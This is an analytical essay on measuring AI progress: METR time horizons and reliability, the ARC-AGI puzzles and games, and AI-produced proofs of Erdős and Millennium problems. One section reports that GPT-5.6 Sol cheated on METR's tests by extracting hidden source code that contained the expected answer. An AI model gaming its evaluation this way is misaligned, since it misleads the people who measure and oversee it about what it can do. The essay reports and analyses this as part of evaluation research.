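A low ratio means that a model fails surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well it does on long ones. This can happen when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model's chance of success halves with each additional hour of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 24 hours on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80% at 41 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours 25 minutes. The ratio is 0.20, even though the error rate on each kind of task is constant. METR's data contain this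 kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails the same task every time, it probably lacks an ability the task requires, and voting among its answers wouldn't help.

The differences between the ratios may be largely noise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They confirmed an earlier METR finding that a curve with the same b for every model predicts held-out results better than separate curves do. If b is the same for every model, so is the ratio, and Opus 4.5 isn't unusually erratic.

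They also found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can change the estimate a lot. Almost all of the increase from there to Mythos Preview's 3 hours is above that range, so it probably reflects a real gain. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

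### Why METR distrusts its longest measurements

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a test needs enough tasks that the model fails. Few such tasks remain for the best models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

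The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An apparent acceleration or slowdown at the top of the chart could therefore be due to chance. When METR moved to its current task suite, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found that the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). This is a fairly weak check for the strongest models because their intervals are so wide.

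Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and METR considers none of these figures reliable.

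METR has since begun to use other tests. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) selected five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

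### Reliability or trend

In 2018, Marcus complained that the answers of deep learning systems couldn't be fully trusted and that engineers found the systems hard to build on. By that standard, a 50% horizon shows little about what one can safely delegate. If a job has ten stages and a model completes each of them 80% of the time, it will finish the whole job only 11% of the time. To finish the job 90% of the time, it would need to complete each stage about 99% of the time. Human professionals make mistakes too, but they often notice them before handing over the work.

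How much reliability matters depends on how long it takes to check the answer. When a program can test the answer in seconds, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the user can run it again. When checking takes as long as doing the work, even a model that succeeds 80% of the time may save no time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also cites METR's own statement that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes, whereas a wrong payment or a deleted database may be impossible to undo. Witkin considers the 80% figures much more modest than the 50% figures, though he accepts that they have improved at a similar rate.

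Defenders rely on that similar rate. If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length a fixed time after they reach 50%. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings short of its 50% horizon, a delay of about two years at the original doubling time of seven months, or 14 months at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives. METR expects similar trends at still higher levels of reliability.

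Nobody has measured the trend at a standard such as 99% reliability. METR explains that measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from existing data doesn't help either, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. For Opus 4.5, a constant error rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, but the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% points, gives about 7 seconds. A critic who wants 99% reliability can therefore fairly say that the defenders' chart doesn't show whether models are approaching it.

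Time horizons may also be growing more slowly outside benchmarks. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI show that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and slower growth isn't a ceiling. But Marcus's objection concerns tasks like these, so these results deserve more weight than another doubling of the horizon on tasks that a program can mark.

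There is at least no general reason why reliability must stop short of 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part that the prompt removes. For the Tower of Hanoi, the ceiling is 1 because the rules and the starting position determine what counts as a solution. For a short story, the ceiling is lower because no prompt can specify everything a reader will like. More training data won't raise that ceiling, but a human writer with the same instructions faces it too, so it isn't specific to learning from a corpus.

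If learning from a corpus imposed its own limit on reliability, the 80% horizon should stop growing while the 50% horizon kept rising. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about sevenfold, although the two estimates come from different task suites. A limit could still exist at 99%. If new models kept failing a few per cent of sound tasks that take a person a minute, and neither scaling nor more inference compute reduced that share, they would have no 99% horizon, however long their 50% horizon became.

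## Learning an unfamiliar task: the ARC-AGI tests

METR takes most of its tasks from software engineering, which models have practiced enormously, so even a long time horizon reveals little about how a model would handle an unfamiliar task. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of this called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, although it is a set of puzzles and not a corpus to learn from. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, now runs three versions, ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

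### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a task shows little unless we know how the program achieved it. Developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it more practice. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of video game situations, each with a good move, and handles every new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any game well, yet it would have almost no ability to generalize. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

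Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. In schematic form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the learner's intelligence is the average over an agreed range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from the practice. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, the one that needed less practice is the more intelligent. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by the word comes down to such efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The ceiling dispute doesn't depend on the word. A model that could learn unfamiliar tasks only from huge amounts of practice would have an important limit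 under any name.

On this account, a fair test uses tasks that neither the test-taker nor its developers have seen, and assumes only knowledge that everybody has. For this shared knowledge, Chollet chose what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the idea that hidden objects still exist, a sense of small numbers, and notions such as "inside" and "symmetrical".

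### One puzzle, step by step

Each ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", followed by a "before" grid without its "after". In one of Chollet's examples, the solver first has to recognise some of the coloured cells as part of a diagonal line and the red ones as an obstacle. Comparing the two grids in a pair then shows that the line continues until it touches the obstacle and rebounds. The solver checks this idea against the other pairs and then draws the missing "after" grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect.

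The original set had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them secret. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. LeGris and colleagues later estimated that the average person scores 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. It tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. They took about five minutes on a typical puzzle, compared with half a minute on the older test.

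| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview version of o3 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best verified score | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
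| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

The 3.0% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on that test. Models have since passed 90% on both of the older tests.

The years before o3 matter most to the dispute about corpora, because developers scaled up pre-training enormously between 2019 and 2024 and this hardly helped with ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, scores rose sharply only when models began to reason before answering, and base models still did poorly in March 2026. This is fairly strong evidence that there is an ability pre-training alone doesn't provide in usable form. But a base model has to start writing the answer grid immediately, and few people could solve a puzzle if they had to colour the first cell before thinking about the rule. As with the ciphers, the failure may be partly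 due to too little inference compute.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can use a few keys and an undo button, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so speed doesn't matter. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is so easy that random play occasionally solves it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation has published 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). It uses 55 secret games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition.

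The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. A completed level earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions. An unfinished level earns nothing. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose that a game has five levels, the baseline is 10 actions for each, and a model completes three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions. They earn 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so the model's score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or 11%, although it finished 60% of the levels. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from outright failure. Thinking between actions is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) emphasises.

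This formula covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts experience gained during the game but not before it. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would score the same as one that had seen none, if both took the same number of actions. The foundation tries to stop such practice from helping by keeping most games secret and making them unlike the public ones, but it doesn't measure how much practice a model has had.

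### What the human score means

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person got at least $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every game solved, and played each game only once. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, though a typical person would fail some of them.

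The foundation's baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so those who gave up don't affect it. Estimates of the average player's score differ widely. OpenAI calculated 48% for the public games from the foundation's logs, while the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the scoring formula makes 48% plausible, since someone who finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores only 25%.

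The human baseline was stricter at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25%. By April the foundation had switched to the middle player, and Opus 4.6's listed score was 0.50%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same brief instructions and no tools, because it feared that a more elaborate harness would contain human solutions. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

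OpenAI objected in July that even the plain harness distorted the results. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames, but level 6 of one public game takes people about 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens.

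Chollet largely accepted the point. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers publish the settings and the cost. In September the foundation tested Astra both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

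| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported at the end of October that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. This fits the company's argument in July that testers should use the same settings as its products. For comparing models, the foundation prefers the Standard harness, which tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under them. But it also accepts the adapter's results as the answer to a different question. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation concluded that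 Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency, though it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

Runs that used actions efficiently could still be expensive. If each cost total covers the 55 games once, the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best adapter run about $340, compared with about $13 per game for the human testers before bonuses.

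TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* relies mainly on the last row of the table, where Astra without reasoning but with the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort without it. TNW also rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. But TNW's title goes too far. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and Astra chose every move. The adapter adds memory, which the human testers had all along, and a person who forgot their reasoning after each action would also play badly. There is a hint of memory's effect in the Standard column, where Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness preserved.

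The network's weights are the same in both columns, so the adapter's score is better evidence of what the network has learned. The Standard score mainly shows how much performance drops when the network has to manage its own memory. Neither score shows that Astra acquired the ability from its corpus. Even the run without reasoning did not use a base model, because turning reasoning off doesn't undo the reinforcement learning that shaped the weights. Separating the effect of the corpus from that of reinforcement learning would require testing Astra's base model on the same games with the same adapter.

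Astra's notes are also relevant to Marcus's view that networks need explicit symbols. Astra invented an algebraic shorthand that could record in one line which moving part to extend, which to retract and in what order. When a third harness let it run code, it wrote a program for the maze, then others for combat and patrols. The foundation credits those results to the model and its tools together, but the network produced the shorthand on its own.

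Other companies' models may benefit from a harness just as much. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The foundation has not verified this claim, and Strands Agents has an obvious reason to publish a high score.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers may have "bought", in Chollet's sense, part of their models' skill on the two older tests, as *ARC-AGI-3* alleges. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers, yet the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training, though this alone doesn't show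 that Google was targeting the test.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre but says his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it. If Astra had practised on such games, its results would still show much more than the ability to look up stored moves. They would show that it can quickly learn a new game of a familiar kind, as Lake and Baroni's network could learn new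 verbs after thousands of similar episodes, but Chollet wanted to measure more than that.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

A solver can also get a grid puzzle right by using a rule the designer never intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (first published October 2025, since revised), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state their rules for puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "above and below". The team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

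In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead sorted the values that occurred least often and chose the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and produced the right answer. But the models read the grids as digits, and the numbering of the colours is arbitrary. Renumbering them could change Claude's answer but would make no difference to a person looking at the picture.

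o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received them as text and could run Python, and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers rested on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% of people's. Counting only right answers with the intended rule would put o3 at about 55% and people at about 68%, so the order would be reversed. The gap is less certain than it looks, however, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those had been unintended, which is unlikely, people would have scored only 54%.

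As with the nested sentences, people and models worked under different conditions. People saw colours and the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts in digits. A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, although Beger and colleagues found that rule and answer matched in over 90% of the cases they checked. The models are also several generations old. Their rules varied between runs too. When the team repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

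When the puzzles were presented as images instead of text, accuracy understated the models' ability to identify the intended rule. o3 stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's competence.

A better-designed score could still expose an unintended rule. In the puzzle about the middle colour, another row where the two rules give different answers would be enough. *PotARCin* (2026) takes this approach to ARC-AGI-1 and tests whether a solver can reuse its inferred rule in closely related cases. The ARC-AGI-3 games do something similar, because a rule that happens to work on an early level will probably fail on a later one and waste actions. Astra was efficient on nearly all levels, so it is unlikely to have relied heavily on such rules.

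### Did the criterion move?

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3 scored 88% on the first test, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Since Astra's success, it has been considering tests of open-ended innovation and of how well AI systems can improve themselves. People who suspect that critics raise the standard whenever a model meets it can cite the foundation's own papers. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test chosen this way will show a large gap at release whatever the models can do elsewhere, which partly explains the 0.50% score in March 2026.

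Chollet answered the general charge in 2019. He argued that people need general intelligence to learn chess, because nobody is born knowing it, but a program may have learned to play well some other way, so beating people at chess never showed that it was intelligent. By his definition, only learning many new skills would show that. He also listed the weaknesses of his own test before any system had come close to passing it: the puzzles might overlap too much, nobody had shown that scores predicted success at anything else, and answers were marked only right or wrong. He suggested letting the solver interact with the task and measuring how much feedback it needed, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 does. The foundation did not wait for models to pass ARC-AGI-2 before introducing ARC-AGI-3. It held a preview competition for the new test in the summer of 2025, a year in which the best competition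 entry on ARC-AGI-2 reached only 24%, by ARC Prize's account.

These facts favour the reading that each test measured only part of the target, but they don't clear Chollet completely. He also wrote in 2019, in what he called a highly speculative claim, that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn from a few demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. Models now score far above the average person on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation explains this partly by training on similar puzzles. That explanation may well be right, but it came after the models succeeded. On the other hand, some later changes helped the models, including the easier human baseline and the decision to publish adapter scores. The foundation admits that it expected efficiency to go on separating people from AI systems and that Astra's results proved it wrong.

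Critics who accept that each test covers only part of the target must also accept that a failure covers only part of it. If a score of 99.9% doesn't prove general intelligence, a score of 0.50% couldn't have proved a general inability to learn unfamiliar tasks. The claim about the method has narrowed since 2019, when Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could make real headway on ARC. The foundation now says this only of base models that answer without reasoning first. The secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 can still test that claim, and a base model that solved most of them without having trained on similar puzzles would refute it.

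## Results that were not in the corpus: open problems in mathematics

Developers can make puzzles similar to ARC's for their models to practise on, because every ARC puzzle was designed by someone who knows its answer. A corpus can't contain the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody knows it yet. This suggests that a single new proof found by a model would refute the claim that models can only restate and recombine what people have written.

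Deciding what counts as new is difficult. A calculator can multiply two long numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, so absence from the corpus is too easy a test. The result should be one that people wanted and had failed to get. Even then it may contain no new idea, because mathematicians also build their proofs largely from known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that a small change to an existing method, which everyone had missed, may solve a famously difficult problem. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of cases. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Further along, it combines known techniques in a way that can amount to genuine research. Experts may need a long time to judge where in this range a proof belongs. A critic who refuses to count combinations of known techniques would also have to dismiss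 most human mathematics.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" ones. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful, since even a specialist had overlooked the papers, but GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions from the literature, which the criterion is meant to exclude.

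Experts in the field therefore have to search the literature before a result can be accepted as new. Someone independent also has to check the proof, because models can write convincing but flawed arguments. The developer has to disclose what people contributed, including who chose the problem and what hints they gave. In January 2026, OpenAI and the company Harmonic said that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work. OpenAI took more care in May, when it announced a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company published supporting remarks by several mathematicians, including Bloom.

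Tao also complains that developers announce successes but not failures. In August, OpenAI presented ten more results and said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A system that solves 1% of such problems would need about 1,000 attempts to produce ten successes, while one that solves half would need about 20, and the two announcements would look the same.

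### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, addresses most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open on his website. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

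A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists five solved problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
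|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring infinite graphs | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

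The fixed list supplies the missing denominator, and the fixed budget stops a developer from raising a score by spending more or trying again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on one in three attempts, it has a 33% chance of solving it with one attempt and a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three. The harness is public and nobody guides the model, so human help can't explain a difference in results between models.

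The budget makes the comparison fair, but the score depends on where the limit is. Astra's two successes in the official run cost $218 and $247, so a $200 limit would have given it 0%. It also disproved problem 1 in that run, for $405. Epoch left that solution out of the score because its software had metered Astra at another model's prices, about half the real ones, and so let it exceed the limit. The Lean requirement may also hide some mathematical ability. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the argument used.

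More money did not help with most of the problems. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all of them failed. If each attempt had had an independent 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time. But this was a limit of one model with one harness, and it is little evidence about the next model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI did not work under Epoch's budget, so 17 out of 68 isn't a benchmark score, but it shows that Astra's score of 3% was not a ceiling.

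### How new were the proofs?

Problem 1 is the oldest of the five and dates from 1931. No two selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, although their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets with a fraction as low as about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can fall below any positive value if n is large enough. The proof uses known tools from ordinary linear algebra to construct a series of matrices that yield the sets.

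The answer to Problem 74 was also unexpected. The problem concerns infinite networks of points and lines in which, after removing a few lines, any finite part can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of lines to remove grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough. A system that only repeated prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the opposite.

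Astra's repeated attempts produced six solutions of problem 74 and four of problem 126. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments in each set. If Astra had been recalling one obscure paper, it would probably have given the same argument each time. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that mathematicians have not yet digested the proofs, so nobody can say with confidence how much in them is new. But these five cases contradict the claim that a model can't produce a result missing from its corpus, unless a critic defines "result" as "new idea" and says which ideas would qualify.

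### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematician Alain Connes described the problems at the time as "totally inaccessible to computers".

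OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had proved that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. The official problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown. Whether solutions can break down without an outside force is still open.

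The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, all running the same model, and took 88 hours. Agents used about 130 billion tokens across the whole effort on the problem. People contributed more than in Epoch's tests. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents to Navier-Stokes after others had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They also used a program to collect the most useful insights, which they shared among the groups.

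GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one. They illustrate the danger with the inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra was supposed to translate this argument, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The check was sound, but it did not show whether the user's written proof was correct. In the Navier-Stokes paper, one step requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code requires five. In another step, the Lean code uses a different bound and a different argument.

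Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. One valid proof is enough for the question of a ceiling. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the argument, because they will read the paper and not the code.

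### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had tried: about 4,000, or about eleven for every group of results. It also said that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These disclosures followed advice from an independent group of mathematicians, which had asked AI companies to publish their models, prompts and compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

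Some results have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some serious errors among those without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The writing also makes checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite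 problems and could not understand it.

Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It released both for experts to study. It also announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted this proof on 10 November, after checking that the statement in its roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had convened the committee. Its members say they do not fully understand the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long and which OpenAI has not published.

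### Whose ideas were they?

A correct proof can still take its main idea from someone else. Scientific American reports that the Navier-Stokes proof uses an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Mathematicians often use published methods, so the result can still be called new. The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, is more serious. They had proved breakdown for fluids without viscosity under an outside force, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a threat to researchers' trust in using AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

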